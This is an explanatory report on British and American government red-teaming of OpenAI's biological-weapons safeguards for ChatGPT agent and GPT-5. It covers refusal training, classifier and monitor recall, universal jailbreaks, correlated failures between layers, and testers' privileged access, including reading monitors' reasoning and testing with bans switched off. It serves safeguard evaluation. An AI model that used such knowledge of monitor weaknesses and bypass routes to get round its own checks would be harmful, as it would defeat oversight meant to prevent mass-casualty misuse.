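# US and UK government testing of OpenAI's biological safeguards for ChatGPT agent and GPT-5

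## The institutes, the products and the purpose of the tests

Between May and August 2025 two government bodies, Britain's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), tested two new OpenAI products, ChatGPT agent and GPT-5. Much of the work concerned biological weapons. OpenAI had built protections to stop people from using the products to make or spread a dangerous pathogen, and it invited the government testers to break them. UK AISI did most of the biological work that OpenAI has described in public. CAISI's best-documented contribution was to examine whether an attacker could hijack the computer session in which ChatGPT agent was working.

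Security specialists call this kind of testing red-teaming, which means attacking a system with its owner's consent to find its weaknesses. The safeguards under attack were the model's training to refuse, automated monitors around the model, and bans on users who seek prohibited content.

Nearly all the public detail about the tests comes from OpenAI, the company that built the safeguards. It publishes a safety document called a system card with each major model, and OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) and OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) both cover the tests. A blog post, OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025), followed in September. The governments published much less. The AI Security Institute's *How we’re working with frontier AI developers to improve model security* and NIST's *CAISI Works with OpenAI and Anthropic to Promote Secure AI Innovation* (2025) are each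 a few paragraphs long and refer readers to the companies' own posts for the findings.

### The two institutes

CAISI is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US Commerce Department's measurement and standards agency. It was called the US AI Safety Institute until June 2025. According to NIST's December 2025 recruitment notice, *Express Interest in Working With CAISI*, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick made the centre industry's main point of contact in the US government for testing and research on frontier AI (the most capable current models). Companies work with it voluntarily.

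The centre formally reports to NIST's director, who reports to the Commerce Secretary, but this arrangement has become less settled since the tests. NIST's director, Arvind Raman, became acting head of the centre in July 2026, when its previous director resigned after three months (Bennet, 2026, *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director*). CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* relayed a report from October 2026 that the administration planned to have three of the centre's senior officials report to the White House instead. The centre's name has also changed again. President Trump told federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence" in place of "artificial intelligence", according to Tom's Hardware's *Trump tells federal agencies to use the term 'Super Intelligence'*, and NIST's official page for the centre is now titled *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards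 for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*.

The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) is a research body within the British government's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. It was called the AI Safety Institute until February 2025. It says it works with companies to give governments a better understanding of AI's risks and to help developers make their systems more secure. Its staff include specialists in adversarial machine learning, the study of how to make AI systems fail on purpose. The American centre gets $10 million a year, about an eighth of UK AISI's budget, according to *Expertos de seguridad de IA de EEUU reportan a la Casa Blanca*, an Associated Press story in Spanish published by América TeVé. NIST lists a joint pre-deployment test that the two ran before 2025, when both still had "Safety" in their names.

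In its September post OpenAI credited the two governments with "deep expertise in machine learning, national security, and metrology", metrology being the science of measurement. National security expertise is valuable in biology because people who know which steps of a weapons programme are hard, and where past attempts failed, tend to work for governments or close to them, and some of what they know is secret. NIST describes close partnerships between CAISI and the rest of the federal government, including the intelligence community, and it recruits biosecurity experts. NIST says the centre's present mandate includes developing test methods with the Departments of Defense, Energy and Homeland Security, although the evaluations it leads are unclassified. Measurement expertise matters because failing to find a way past the safeguards means little unless someone can say how hard the testers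 tried and how good they were.

OpenAI praises UK AISI most concretely for its technical skill, especially its ability to use knowledge of a system's design to attack that system, and says the team also understood biosecurity. It does not identify any secret government information that changed a biological test. Government staff benefit too, because they see the state of the technology first-hand.

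### The two products

OpenAI released ChatGPT agent on 17 July 2025. An ordinary chatbot answers questions, whereas this product carries out tasks. OpenAI describes it as a combination of two earlier tools: deep research, which searches many sources and writes long reports, and Operator, which works a web browser much as a person would. It can also run code, and it can reach a user's files through services such as Google Drive. The underlying model comes from the same family as o3, an earlier OpenAI reasoning model. (A reasoning model writes out a chain of thought, its working, before it answers.)

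The product interested biosecurity specialists because it could search for and combine sources. Eight staff of SecureBio, an organisation that studies biological risks, tried a version without its trained refusals. They found it better than o3 on tasks that benefit from combining many sources, and about as capable on tasks that gain little from it. They judged that this gave the product some qualitatively new abilities that would be particularly useful to a malicious user.

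GPT-5 followed on 7 August 2025. It combines a fast model, gpt-5-main, for most questions, a slower reasoning model, gpt-5-thinking, for hard ones, and a router that picks between them. The biological concerns centre on gpt-5-thinking, the successor to o3. SecureBio found its capabilities broadly similar to o3's. OpenAI used the same monitoring models for GPT-5 as for ChatGPT agent, so a weakness in them could affect both products. It also sold outside developers access to gpt-5-thinking for use in their own software, which made the model available to people whom OpenAI could not always identify.

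### Why the launches depended on the safeguards

Under the Preparedness Framework, OpenAI's rulebook for severe risks, a model reaches the High level in biology when it could meaningfully help a novice to cause severe harm. OpenAI treated both ChatGPT agent and gpt-5-thinking as High, though it wrote that it had no "definitive evidence" that either model had reached the threshold. For ChatGPT agent, it argued that its previous models were already on the cusp and that a series of small improvements could take a model over the threshold without any one of them looking dramatic. It also placed gpt-5-thinking on the cusp, but treated it as High mainly to prepare the organisation for later updates that might be more capable.

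Under the framework, OpenAI must protect a model labeled High with safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm, so the strength of the safeguards became a condition of launch. OpenAI set this condition itself, and an internal advisory group decided whether the company had met it. OpenAI describes no government sign-off in either system card.

### Two kinds of test

A capability evaluation measures what a model can do. In one such evaluation, OpenAI gave ChatGPT agent 108 descriptions of common laboratory procedures, each with a serious error added and an account of the failed result, and asked it to explain how to fix the procedure. ChatGPT agent scored higher than any earlier OpenAI model in the comparison but below 42%, the median score of 19 scientists with doctorates. Testers usually run capability evaluations on a helpful-only model, a version with its trained refusals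 removed, because refusals would hide the ability they want to measure.

In a safeguard test, testers try to get a model to do what its protections are meant to prevent. For ChatGPT agent, OpenAI gave CAISI and UK AISI early access to prototypes of the system and a set of specific queries about biological risk. The testers used these queries to attack both the model and its monitors. A successful attack reveals a failure in the safeguards, which is useful if OpenAI can fix it before anyone hostile finds it.

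SecureBio's work on GPT-5 shows that a model can do badly on one kind of test and well on the other. On an exercise in designing DNA fragments, the helpful-only version of gpt-5-thinking scored 0.975 out of 1, while the ordinary version refused every prompt in the same group of evaluations. The safeguards account for that difference, but it is weak evidence of their strength because plain requests are the easiest to refuse. A determined person will then disguise the request or split it up, and safeguard red-teaming starts with those attempts.

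Both kinds of test can make a product look safer than it is. OpenAI calls its capability results a lower bound, since better prompting or further training might draw out more capability. Similarly, testers who find no way past the safeguards might have found one with more time. OpenAI says CAISI and UK AISI ran both kinds of test on gpt-5-thinking.

### Universal jailbreaks

A jailbreak is a way of getting a model to produce what its safeguards should withhold. Many jailbreaks are narrow, such as a framing that works for one question but fails on the next. A universal jailbreak is a single method that gets past the safeguards for most harmful requests in a domain. OpenAI's bug bounty invites selected researchers to report universal jailbreaks, and an entrant has to complete a "ladder" of several steps using one strategy throughout.

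OpenAI worries about these most because of its threat model, its picture of who might attack and how. The company worked with outside biosecurity experts to map how someone might obtain or modify a known respiratory virus and turn it into a weapon. They catalogued dozens of techniques, then marked the steps where failure would stop or badly slow an attacker and where AI would help most. From this, OpenAI concluded that an attacker would have to probe the model persistently, over "weeks or months", to cause harm with its help.

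Seven outside experts each spent three to five hours with a helpful-only version of ChatGPT agent and reached a similar conclusion. They thought that inexperienced users would still need laboratory skill and judgement, and that the model's mistakes could waste months of a semi-experienced person's work and thousands of dollars. They saw the real threat as a resourceful and persistent novice.

If causing harm takes dozens of answers, a trick that yields only one is of little use to an attacker. He needs a new trick for the next step, and each failed attempt gives the monitors another chance to flag his account. A universal jailbreak removes most of that work because the attacker has to find it only once and can then use it for the whole sequence of questions. OpenAI therefore made preventing universal jailbreaks the core of its safeguards work, and UK AISI's testers searched for them.

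The argument depends on the assumption of a long campaign. OpenAI's threat model also covers trained experts, who presumably need fewer answers than novices, so a narrow jailbreak at the right step might be enough for them. OpenAI lists another remaining risk, which it rates as low, that a user could piece together harmless-looking information over many sessions without a jailbreak. It concedes that its analysis is sensitive to its assumptions about attackers' motives, resources and effort, and promises to revisit them as conditions change.

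### Sequence of events

- May 2025: UK AISI begins red-teaming OpenAI's safeguards against biological misuse, including those meant for ChatGPT agent and GPT-5. The earliest rounds use o3 and an older set of protections.
- June 2025: The US AI Safety Institute becomes CAISI.
- 17 July 2025: OpenAI releases ChatGPT agent, the first product that it treats as High capability in biology. CAISI, which had early access, goes on to red-team the released product for security holes.
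- 7 August 2025: OpenAI releases GPT-5, after giving both institutes early access to gpt-5-thinking.
- 12 September 2025: OpenAI and its competitor Anthropic publish accounts of their work with CAISI and UK AISI, and UK AISI issues its own short statement the same day.

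## How OpenAI's biological safeguards worked

OpenAI's safeguards had to handle some requests without knowing whether they came from a vaccine researcher or someone planning an attack. For example, either might need to ask ChatGPT agent why a virus will not grow in the laboratory.

OpenAI described its plan for layered protections in *Preparing for future AI capabilities in biology* (2025), a month before it released ChatGPT agent. Early versions of the protections already ran on o3, which OpenAI rated below the High level. The company used that trial period to improve the monitors and human review process.

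### Sorting biological content

All the layers rely on one written scheme for classifying content, which OpenAI calls its biological threat taxonomy. It has published the three most important categories:

- Biological weaponisation is help that OpenAI associates with real weapons programmes and considers unlikely to have any legitimate use. Its examples are hiding an order from the screening that DNA suppliers carry out and making an attack more effective.
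- High-risk dual-use biology is any help that would meaningfully assist someone in designing, modifying, propagating, stabilising or deploying a self-replicating biological agent. Work on vaccines and drugs can fall into this category too.
- Low-risk dual-use biology consists of general explanations and overviews that would not directly enable anyone to run an experiment or obtain materials.

Specific advice on the failing virus culture would probably count as high-risk dual use, while a textbook account of how viruses reproduce would be low-risk. The boundary therefore depends heavily on how detailed and usable an answer is, not just on its topic. Experts disagree about where the boundary should be, and OpenAI acknowledges that some high-risk content could get through as a result. However, it argues that its policy is cautious enough that needless refusals are more likely.

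### Training the model to hold back

OpenAI trained ChatGPT agent to refuse every request for weaponisation help and never to give detailed, actionable help on dual-use topics. The agent could still discuss in general terms why virus cultures fail, but it was not supposed to troubleshoot a particular culture. OpenAI reasoned that high-level answers support experts but leave novices without the detail they need. However, a trained attacker could fill in some of the missing steps.

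For GPT-5, OpenAI added a training method it calls safe completions. Earlier training taught models either to help fully or to refuse, depending on whether the request looked acceptable. OpenAI found this approach brittle when users hid their purpose. Safe-completion training teaches the model to make its answer as helpful as the safety policy allows, without having to judge whether the user is honest. OpenAI found that this substantially improved both safety and helpfulness compared with refusal-based training.

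OpenAI used two sets of difficult prompts to measure how much protection training gave without the monitors. Experienced red-teamers with doctorates relevant to biosafety wrote the first set during a campaign against a pre-release version of ChatGPT agent. The second was a heavily filtered set of borderline and high-risk prompts resembling those that real users send. The score is the proportion of responses that were safe, meaning that the model refused or kept its answer general. In July, OpenAI published results for the agent and, for comparison, o4-mini, a smaller reasoning model. It added the GPT-5 models and o3 in August.

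| Model | Safe responses to red-teamers' prompts | Safe responses to prompts resembling real traffic |
|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 0.779 | 0.905 |
| o3 | 0.829 | 0.899 |
| ChatGPT agent (release candidate) | 0.879 | 0.969 |
| gpt-5-thinking | 0.921 | 0.957 |
| gpt-5-thinking-mini | 0.936 | 0.968 |

On the red-teamers' prompts, ChatGPT agent gave an unsafe response about 12% of the time and gpt-5-thinking about 8%. OpenAI says its other safeguards have to work in these cases.

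The improvement from the agent to gpt-5-thinking is uncertain. The red-teamers had designed their attacks to beat the agent, and new attacks designed for gpt-5-thinking might have produced a lower score. On the second set, gpt-5-thinking did slightly worse than the agent. OpenAI did not publish the number of prompts or margins of error for these scores, so small differences are hard to interpret.

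### The two filters

OpenAI placed two automated filters around the model. During a conversation, they scan the user's messages, the model's calls to external tools and its final output at several points in each turn. Checking tool calls is important because an agent can gather material from websites and files as well as draw on its training. OpenAI ran the filters on all ChatGPT agent traffic and later extended them to all traffic for gpt-5-thinking and gpt-5-thinking-mini.

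The topical classifier is a fast model that only determines whether content concerns biology. If so, the system passes the content to the reasoning monitor, which determines what category of the taxonomy a response belongs to, if any, and therefore whether the user may see it. In the virus example, the classifier should pass the exchange on. The monitor should then allow a general answer but block detailed troubleshooting, even if the agent's training has failed and it has already written the advice.

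OpenAI acknowledged that even when the final answer was blocked, users might briefly see prohibited information in a summary of the agent's chain of thought or in the on-screen record of its work. It thought these glimpses were unlikely to contain enough usable detail to cause harm.

OpenAI measured the filters by recall, the share of relevant items that a filter catches, and precision, the share of flagged items that are relevant. A filter that flagged everything would have perfect recall but poor precision.

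For the topical classifier, OpenAI used prompts and responses representative of ordinary traffic. Synthetic labels, presumably assigned by another model, marked each item as biological or not. OpenAI then chose a setting that gave a recall of at least 0.95, which resulted in a recall of 0.960 and a precision of 0.737. At these rates, if a batch of traffic contained 1,000 biological items, the classifier would pass 960 of them to the reasoning monitor and miss 40, and it would also pass on about 340 non-biological items. The unnecessary referrals do little damage because the monitor still has to judge them, but the misses are more serious because the monitor never receives them.

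The test set for the reasoning monitor was harder. It included jailbreaks that had got past an earlier version of the monitor and examples on the border between high-risk and low-risk biology. Biology experts labelled every example and calibrated their judgements against one another. The monitor's recall was 0.838 and its precision 0.647. On a similar set containing 1,000 prohibited responses, it would catch 838, miss 162, and also flag about 460 responses that the policy allowed. A false alarm at this stage directly affects someone with a legitimate question. OpenAI said it had deliberately favoured recall over precision and accepted that the filters would sometimes block safe uses.

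Axios' *OpenAI warns models with higher bioweapons risk are imminent* (2025) quoted an OpenAI representative as saying in June 2025 that the company needed "near perfection". The monitor's recall of 0.838 is well short of that. The comparison is somewhat unfair, since OpenAI chose the examples for their difficulty and the monitor probably does better on blatant requests. But OpenAI already knew about the jailbreaks in the test and could improve the monitor with them in mind, so a new attack might evade it more often.

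OpenAI also reported "system reliability" above 99.9% for both filters. It did not define the term, which probably refers to how consistently the filters ran, since the other figures show that their judgements were right less than 99.9% of the time.

OpenAI reprinted the same filter results when it released GPT-5. It ran no new accuracy tests on the monitoring models because they were the same, though a prototype of the monitoring system was active during red-teaming of GPT-5. New accuracy tests would have been useful because safe completions encourage the model to give partial answers to dual-use questions that an older model might have refused. This could produce more of the borderline material that is hard for the monitor to classify.

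### Account enforcement and repairs

Besides filtering content as it passes through, OpenAI takes action against the accounts of people who break its rules, though this can take longer. It scans conversations for breaches of its usage policies, using automated systems and human reviewers who include experts on biological threats. It bans people who try to use the product to create a biological threat and looks for banned users who return through other accounts. In extreme cases it may notify the police. Under the plan OpenAI published in June, a blocked response also triggers an automated review, with a person joining in when necessary.

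OpenAI expects enforcement to limit the damage when the model gives harmful help and the filters let it through. The company claims that it will detect the misuse and respond before severe harm follows. Like the focus on universal jailbreaks, this claim assumes that the user needs help over a long period, because a user who needed only one answer would already have it when a reviewer opened the case.

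OpenAI tested this process by sending two days of red-team traffic through it. Every red-teamer active in that period entered the queue for high-risk human review, and staff reviewed and banned their accounts. The exercise showed that the process could identify and ban people who were attacking the product intensively. A patient attacker would be harder to notice, particularly if they spread requests across several accounts. OpenAI did not publish how long the bans took or how often the process flags legitimate biologists.

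Banning an attacker does not fix the vulnerability they found, so OpenAI set up a rapid remediation team to do that. The team's reports come mainly from social media and other outside channels, the bug bounty, and jailbreaks that OpenAI detects in its own traffic. The team checks that an attack can be reproduced and that the safeguards missed it. It can then patch the automated systems, change the content policy, add the attack to future safety tests, or recommend that OpenAI retrain the model.

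Some biologists need the answers that these safeguards withhold. OpenAI planned a trusted access programme for vetted customers in fields such as biodefence and the life sciences. These customers would receive detailed answers to dual-use questions but no help with weaponisation. The virologist in the example might qualify through an employer. The programme would make OpenAI partly dependent on its customers' security, because an attacker inside an approved institution would face looser filters.

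The filters and bans work only when people use the model through OpenAI's systems. Someone who stole a helpful-only version and ran it elsewhere would face none of the protections described so far, so OpenAI also counts controls on access to its model files among its biological safeguards.

### Additional measures for GPT-5 in the API

GPT-5 was the first model with High biological capability that OpenAI offered through its API, the interface that lets developers build a model into their own software. This complicated account enforcement, because an app may send requests from thousands of users through one developer's account. If some of those requests are dangerous, OpenAI may not be able to tell whether the developer or a customer is responsible. Closing the account would stop the attacker from using it, but would also cut off every other user of the app.

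OpenAI added a field called safety_identifier, in which developers can send a stable code for each end user. It advises them to create the code by hashing the person's username or email address, which conceals the original. OpenAI can then trace suspicious requests to one user without learning who that person is. It may delay the model's output to a flagged user until the monitor has cleared it, or run the monitor while the model is writing and stop the response partway through. It can also refuse all later requests with the same code.

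Developers did not have to use the field. If OpenAI saw repeated requests for harmful biological information, it would recommend that they adopt it, and it could withdraw access from those who declined. The field is still optional, according to the current developer documentation. If an organisation that does not use it repeatedly reaches high risk thresholds, it receives an error and a warning email, and if the requests continue, usually for seven days, it loses access to the model. A ban on an individual code can fail because the app may give the same person a new account and a new code. OpenAI tells developers to prevent this but relies on them to do it.

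OpenAI looks for signs that developers themselves are trying to get around the biological safeguards, and may respond by withholding output, reviewing the account or suspending it. It also reserved the right to ask for identity or payment information before granting full access to gpt-5-thinking and gpt-5-thinking-mini.

Some business customers have zero data retention agreements, under which OpenAI does not keep the model's output. When GPT-5 launched, OpenAI said that it still screened these customers' output for biological and chemical risk and could act on what it found. A year later, OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) acknowledged that the existing systems assessed each interaction individually, although some serious risks become visible only across several. This is a significant gap, because no stored history would connect the questions an attacker asked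 over a long campaign.

OpenAI's proposed remedy, Private Safety Processing, looks for patterns across related interactions. According to Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026), the company would receive only a narrowly defined safety signal, not the underlying prompts or responses.

### An illustrative calculation

OpenAI did not publish a failure rate for ChatGPT agent's model and filters working together. A rough calculation from its separate figures shows that the layers combined would fail less often than any single layer, provided that they fail independently.

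The two filters come first. To block a prohibited response, the topical classifier has to recognise the biology and the reasoning monitor then has to recognise the danger. If their errors are unrelated, the chance that both succeed is

0.960 × 0.838 ≈ 0.804.

Together, the classifier and the monitor would miss 19.6% of prohibited responses, slightly more than the monitor would miss alone. The classifier reduces the amount of content the slower monitor has to check, but it also gives attackers another way to bypass the safeguards, because content that evades the classifier never reaches the monitor.

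The model's training works differently, as an extra barrier. A prohibited response gets to the user only if the model writes it and the filters then miss it. The agent answered unsafely on 12.1% of the red-teamers' prompts, which gives

0.121 × 0.196 ≈ 0.024.

About 2.4% of those hard prompts would pass every layer. The same calculation for gpt-5-thinking gives about 1.5%.

If 2.4% of attempts succeeded, an attacker would need about 42 attempts on average for each success. Ten separate answers would take more than 400 attempts, any of which might lead a reviewer to notice the account. On these assumptions, even imperfect layers would make a long campaign slow and conspicuous.

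### Why the layers can fail together

The 2.4% figure is not a reliable estimate of the real risk, because it combines results from three different tests. OpenAI tested the model's training against expert attacks, the classifier on ordinary traffic, and the monitor on a selection of difficult cases. The classifier may do worse when someone disguises a biological question, and the monitor may do better when an answer is obviously dangerous.

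Even figures from a single test set would leave the most important quantity unknown. The correct calculation is

P(every layer fails) = P(the model answers unsafely) × P(the filters miss the answer, given that the model answered unsafely).

OpenAI's published results include an estimate of the first term but not the second. Suppose the filters would miss 19.6% of the red-teamers' prompts. If the model handled all of those prompts safely anyway, nothing harmful would get through. If the missed prompts included every one that the model answered unsafely, unsafe answers to 12.1% of the red-teamers' prompts would get through. The separate scores are consistent with any result between these extremes, and 2.4% is correct only if the filters' failures and the model's are unrelated.

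The model's training and the filters are likely to share some failures because they use the same taxonomy. If OpenAI misplaces a dangerous technique in the low-risk category, the model may explain it and the monitor may let the explanation through. Similar ways of disguising a request may also get past several models at once. FAR.AI, an outside group that tested the agent, warned that the system relied heavily on monitoring the agent's reasoning and tool use, which made that monitoring a potential single point of failure.

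The monitor can help when a disguised request misleads the model about what the user wants, because it examines the answer, which has to be readable to be useful. FAR.AI thought monitoring the reasoning was more robust than checking only the final output, because the monitor could take the model's intent into account.

Test results for OpenAI's later GPT-5.6 models give some evidence that failures of its safeguards are connected. The *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) says that OpenAI trained the refusals separately from the classifiers "to decorrelate our safeguards". In tests on difficult biological material, the monitoring system had a recall of 87.7% on prompts, 89.7% on responses and 94.8% overall. If the prompt and response checks had failed independently, their combined recall would have been about 98.7%. The system missed 5.2%, roughly four times the 1.3% expected from independent failures.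 This comparison assumes that the three figures come from the same conversations and that a flag from either check counted as a catch, but OpenAI does not state either.

Attackers make the problem worse because they can keep experimenting and reuse whatever works, while an average failure rate describes a fixed set of prompts. If only one disguise in a thousand defeated every layer, testing disguises at random would give a failure rate of 0.1%, but someone who found the working disguise could succeed almost every time. A universal jailbreak has this effect, and it would reduce the 400 attempts in the earlier example to little more than ten.

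Testers therefore have to attack the complete product to see whether one method defeats the model and the filters together, and whether OpenAI has connected the parts properly. OpenAI later reported that UK AISI had found configuration faults that let malicious content enter or leave the product without triggering moderation. Accuracy tests on the filters could not have revealed those faults, because the content never triggered the filters.

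Testing only the complete product can hide weak layers. If the reasoning monitor stops every attack, testers learn little about the model's training, which may be so weak that one new trick against the monitor would defeat all the safeguards. Testers can switch off some layers and attack the rest to see how much protection each one provides and which need repair. They can also develop an attack on each layer separately and then try to combine them. UK AISI tested both individual model responses and the finished product, and OpenAI disabled selected protections to make this possible.

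## What access UK AISI received

According to OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025), the company normally lets outside assessors use models that it has released or is about to release, and gives deeper access when it thinks a test requires it. UK AISI received much more than the default. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI to build more secure AI systems* (September 2025) lists five kinds of access: prototype safeguards, helpful-only models, internal policy text on biological misuse, the monitors' chains of thought, and the selective disabling of mitigations and enforcement.

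OpenAI disclosed this access in stages. In July it mentioned the prototypes, the policy text and the monitors' reasoning. In its August system card it added the design of the monitoring system. In its September post it mentioned the helpful-only models and said it had switched off its banning system for the testers. The AI Security Institute has confirmed that it received in-depth access, including non-public tools and details of the safeguards, but it did not itemise them.

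### What each kind of access made possible

Access to prototype safeguards let UK AISI start testing before the products were released. Outsiders can attack only released products, so other people may already be able to exploit any weakness they find. With a prototype, OpenAI can fix the weakness before launch and give testers the new version to attack. But a prototype may differ from the final product. UK AISI's early attacks on o3, for example, mattered for ChatGPT agent only because they also worked on early versions of the agent.

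With a helpful-only model, testers can produce harmful answers and see whether the monitor catches them. An outsider would first have to jailbreak the ordinary model to get each answer, and if it kept refusing, they would learn nothing about the monitor. Some jailbreaks also make a model's answers worse, and UK AISI could check for this by comparing them with the helpful-only model's answers. An outsider who gets a vague answer cannot easily tell whether the jailbreak degraded it or the model lacked the information. OpenAI says only that it had removed "certain guardrails" from these versions, so some protections may have remained.

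Testers could see from the policy text where OpenAI had drawn the line between permitted and prohibited biology. Without it, they would have had to guess from what the product blocked. If ChatGPT agent gives a detailed answer about a failing virus culture, the monitor may have misapplied the policy, or the policy may wrongly allow the answer. These faults need different fixes, and a tester who has read the policy can tell which one occurred. OpenAI had reason to want the policy checked for gaps, since its own threat model lists incomplete policy coverage as a weakness that an attacker might exploit.

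The monitors' chains of thought showed UK AISI why an attack had worked or failed. An ordinary user sees only whether an answer appears. If the monitor blocks it, the user does not know whether the monitor was certain or nearly let it through. A tester who can read the monitor's reasoning might see that it recognised the virus but misjudged how much the answer would help, and can aim the next attempt at that mistake. The written reasoning may not fully explain the verdict, but it is much more informative than a block. (OpenAI gave several other organisations the reasoning of the model under test, so that they could look for deception. UK AISI's listed access concerned the reasoning of the monitors.)

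Disabling selected mitigations let UK AISI test the rest in isolation. For example, if the topical classifier was off, testers could send everything to the reasoning monitor and find out what it misses. An outsider always faces the whole system and may not know which part stopped an attack. Disabling enforcement also lets testers continue after doing things that would normally get them banned.

OpenAI also built custom test configurations, which were not available to the public, in response to what UK AISI found. If an early result suggested that one component was weak, the testers could ask for a configuration that isolated it.

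### Efficiency and realism

This access helps testers find more weaknesses per hour, but it makes their successes harder to interpret. If UK AISI gets past the safeguards after reading the policy and the monitor's reasoning, it has shown that a weakness exists, but not how likely someone without that access would be to find it. OpenAI says in its own defence that some of the failures would be "much more difficult" for malicious users to encounter.

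That is probably true, but it applies more to finding an attack than to using one. Someone who develops a jailbreak using inside information can write it down, and a person without that information may then be able to copy it. The difficulty of finding the jailbreak protects the public only until someone else finds it or the method leaks.

Giving testers advantages that attackers lack also makes sense because a government team is small and has a few months, while a popular product may face many attackers for years. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), a paper from Google DeepMind, proposes compensating for this by giving red teams full knowledge of the safeguards or by loosening the safeguards' thresholds. Nobody has a reliable way to work out how much extra access makes up for a given lack of time, and the paper says that relating the difficulty of an attack to the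 overall risk needs more research.

Deep access makes a failed attack more informative. Outsiders with ordinary accounts who find nothing in a week may have needed more time, but if specialists who know the design and face no bans find nothing, an ordinary attacker seems much less likely to succeed. UK AISI's access was therefore well suited to finding faults, and to providing reassurance if testers stopped finding them, but poorly suited to estimating how often real users would get past the safeguards.

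OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) recommends that a safeguard test match the adversary it is meant to represent and that the report state which safeguards were active and how much effort the testers spent. Testers who spend too little effort can miss a serious attack, while too much effort can make a problem look more likely or severe than it is. OpenAI's 2025 accounts of UK AISI's work describe the access in some detail but don't give the hours spent or the number of attempts, although OpenAI did publish the hours that FAR.AI spent testing the same products.

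### Testing with the bans switched off

The suspension of bans matters most for interpreting the results, because OpenAI relies on bans to stop the long campaigns it fears. Its systems still flagged UK AISI's activity during the tests, so there is a record of how often the monitors were triggered, but not of when OpenAI would have acted on those flags.

| Result with bans off | What it establishes | What it leaves open |
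|---|---|---|
| An attack beats the model's refusals, but a monitor catches the answer | The model's training is insufficient by itself | How long a real user could keep trying |
| An attack beats the refusals and every real-time monitor | The tested version has a serious weakness | Whether an outsider could develop the attack before losing access |
| Developing the attack triggers many flags | The monitors noticed the preparation | How many flags lead to a ban, and how quickly |
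| The testers find no successful attack | Success is hard even with inside knowledge and no bans | Whether more time or another team would change the result |

An invented example shows why the link between flags and bans matters. Suppose an attacker has to trigger 200 flags to develop a jailbreak, and each flag has an independent 2% chance of leading to a ban. The chance of finishing on one account is

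0.98^200 ≈ 0.018,

or about 1.8%, which looks like strong protection. But if the attacker can open a new account after each ban and continue from the same point, they should expect only about four bans on the way to success (200 × 0.02). Enforcement would then cost them four accounts and some time. The protection therefore depends heavily on whether OpenAI recognises people who return, and testers whom OpenAI never bans cannot measure that.

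Flags raised during development also give no protection against someone who gets a finished jailbreak from another person, because that user starts with a method that works. OpenAI might still catch them later through other defences, by reviewing accounts or finding the published jailbreak.

It can still be sensible to test without bans. The AI Security Institute's *Making safeguard evaluations actionable*, published in May 2025, the month the red-teaming began, points out that testing every safeguard at once is often impractical. It recommends testing components separately and combining the results. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (2025), which the institute wrote with outside researchers, explains how a developer could do this:

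1. Experts on the threat write a representative set of harmful requests.
2. Red-teamers try to get those requests answered. For each tester, the developer plots the time spent against the number of requests fulfilled.
3. The developer adjusts the resulting curves for safeguards that it assessed separately, such as account bans, and extends them into a smooth trend.

The developer can then use the result to model how much the delay would reduce real misuse. With this approach, leaving the bans off is acceptable as long as someone accounts for them later.

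The two-day enforcement exercise gave OpenAI some of the necessary data, but the company did not publish how many harmful answers the red-teamers received before their bans, or an adjusted estimate for UK AISI's attacks. Its statement that a real attacker would eventually lose their account is a reasonable inference from the flags, but it is not based on a measurement of how long that would take.

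### Who chose the questions

For ChatGPT agent, OpenAI supplied the biological queries that UK AISI and CAISI used in their attacks. It also wrote the definition of biological misuse that governed UK AISI's work. The GPT-5 system card does not say who wrote the queries for that model.

There are practical reasons for this arrangement. A shared set of questions lets OpenAI compare one round of testing with the next, and a written policy reduces arguments over whether an answer counts as a failure. OpenAI had also developed its threat model with outside biosecurity experts, so the questions may well have reflected more than its staff's opinions. Government specialists might also hesitate to give a company their own list of the most dangerous questions.

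But using questions supplied by OpenAI limits what the tests can find. Whether a jailbreak is universal depends on the list of requests it is tested against. If OpenAI's list omitted an important route to a weapon, UK AISI could have tested every question on it and still learned nothing about that route. OpenAI could also prepare its safeguards with the list in mind, even without intending to game the test. Successes on these questions are therefore less reassuring, but failures are no less serious, because choosing the questions gave OpenAI an advantage.

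UK AISI was more independent in how it attacked, because its staff devised their own methods. They had enough biological expertise to recognise a dangerous answer that the policy allowed. They also had the policy text, so they could criticise it. OpenAI does not report whether they challenged its definitions or proposed further questions.

The Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Technical Report on Third Party Assessments* (2025), from an industry group that OpenAI helped to found, says that outside assessments can confirm a developer's claims, bring independent methods and supplement the developer's expertise. UK AISI devised its own attacks on ChatGPT agent, but OpenAI had largely defined the problem they addressed. A second set of questions, written by government biologists and kept from OpenAI until the test, would also have checked that definition. UK AISI again used malicious queries provided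 by OpenAI when it tested the cybersecurity safeguards of the later GPT-5.5.

### The institute's own standard

In February 2025, before the red-teaming began, UK AISI published *Principles for safeguard evaluation*, which recommends five steps for developers: state what the safeguards must achieve and against whom, describe the safeguards they plan to use, gather evidence that these work, plan regular reassessments, and decide whether all of this is sufficient. The post does not prescribe a minimum level of access for outside testers, but each step implies something they need to see.

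OpenAI's arrangement does well on the middle steps. UK AISI learned from the design information what the safeguards were supposed to do. The institute recommends testing safeguards both singly and together, and OpenAI made both possible. It also recommends reassessment because new jailbreaks appear, and OpenAI made the collaboration ongoing rather than tying it to a single launch. The first step is more mixed, because OpenAI had stated its requirements and the attackers it had in mind but chose both itself.

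The largest gap in the materials OpenAI lists as given to UK AISI is the full version of its internal Safeguards Report. OpenAI's advisory group used the report to judge the protections sufficient, and the system cards contain a public summary. UK AISI sees value in developers showing their full justification to relevant third parties for criticism. If the testers did not see the full report, they could find weaknesses in the safeguards but could not properly examine OpenAI's argument that the remaining risk was acceptable.

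### Anthropic's arrangement

Anthropic published an account of its own work with the two institutes, *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025), on the same day as OpenAI. According to this account, both institutes tested several versions of Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers, which detect and block jailbreaks, on models including Claude Opus 4 and 4.1. They tested before and after release.

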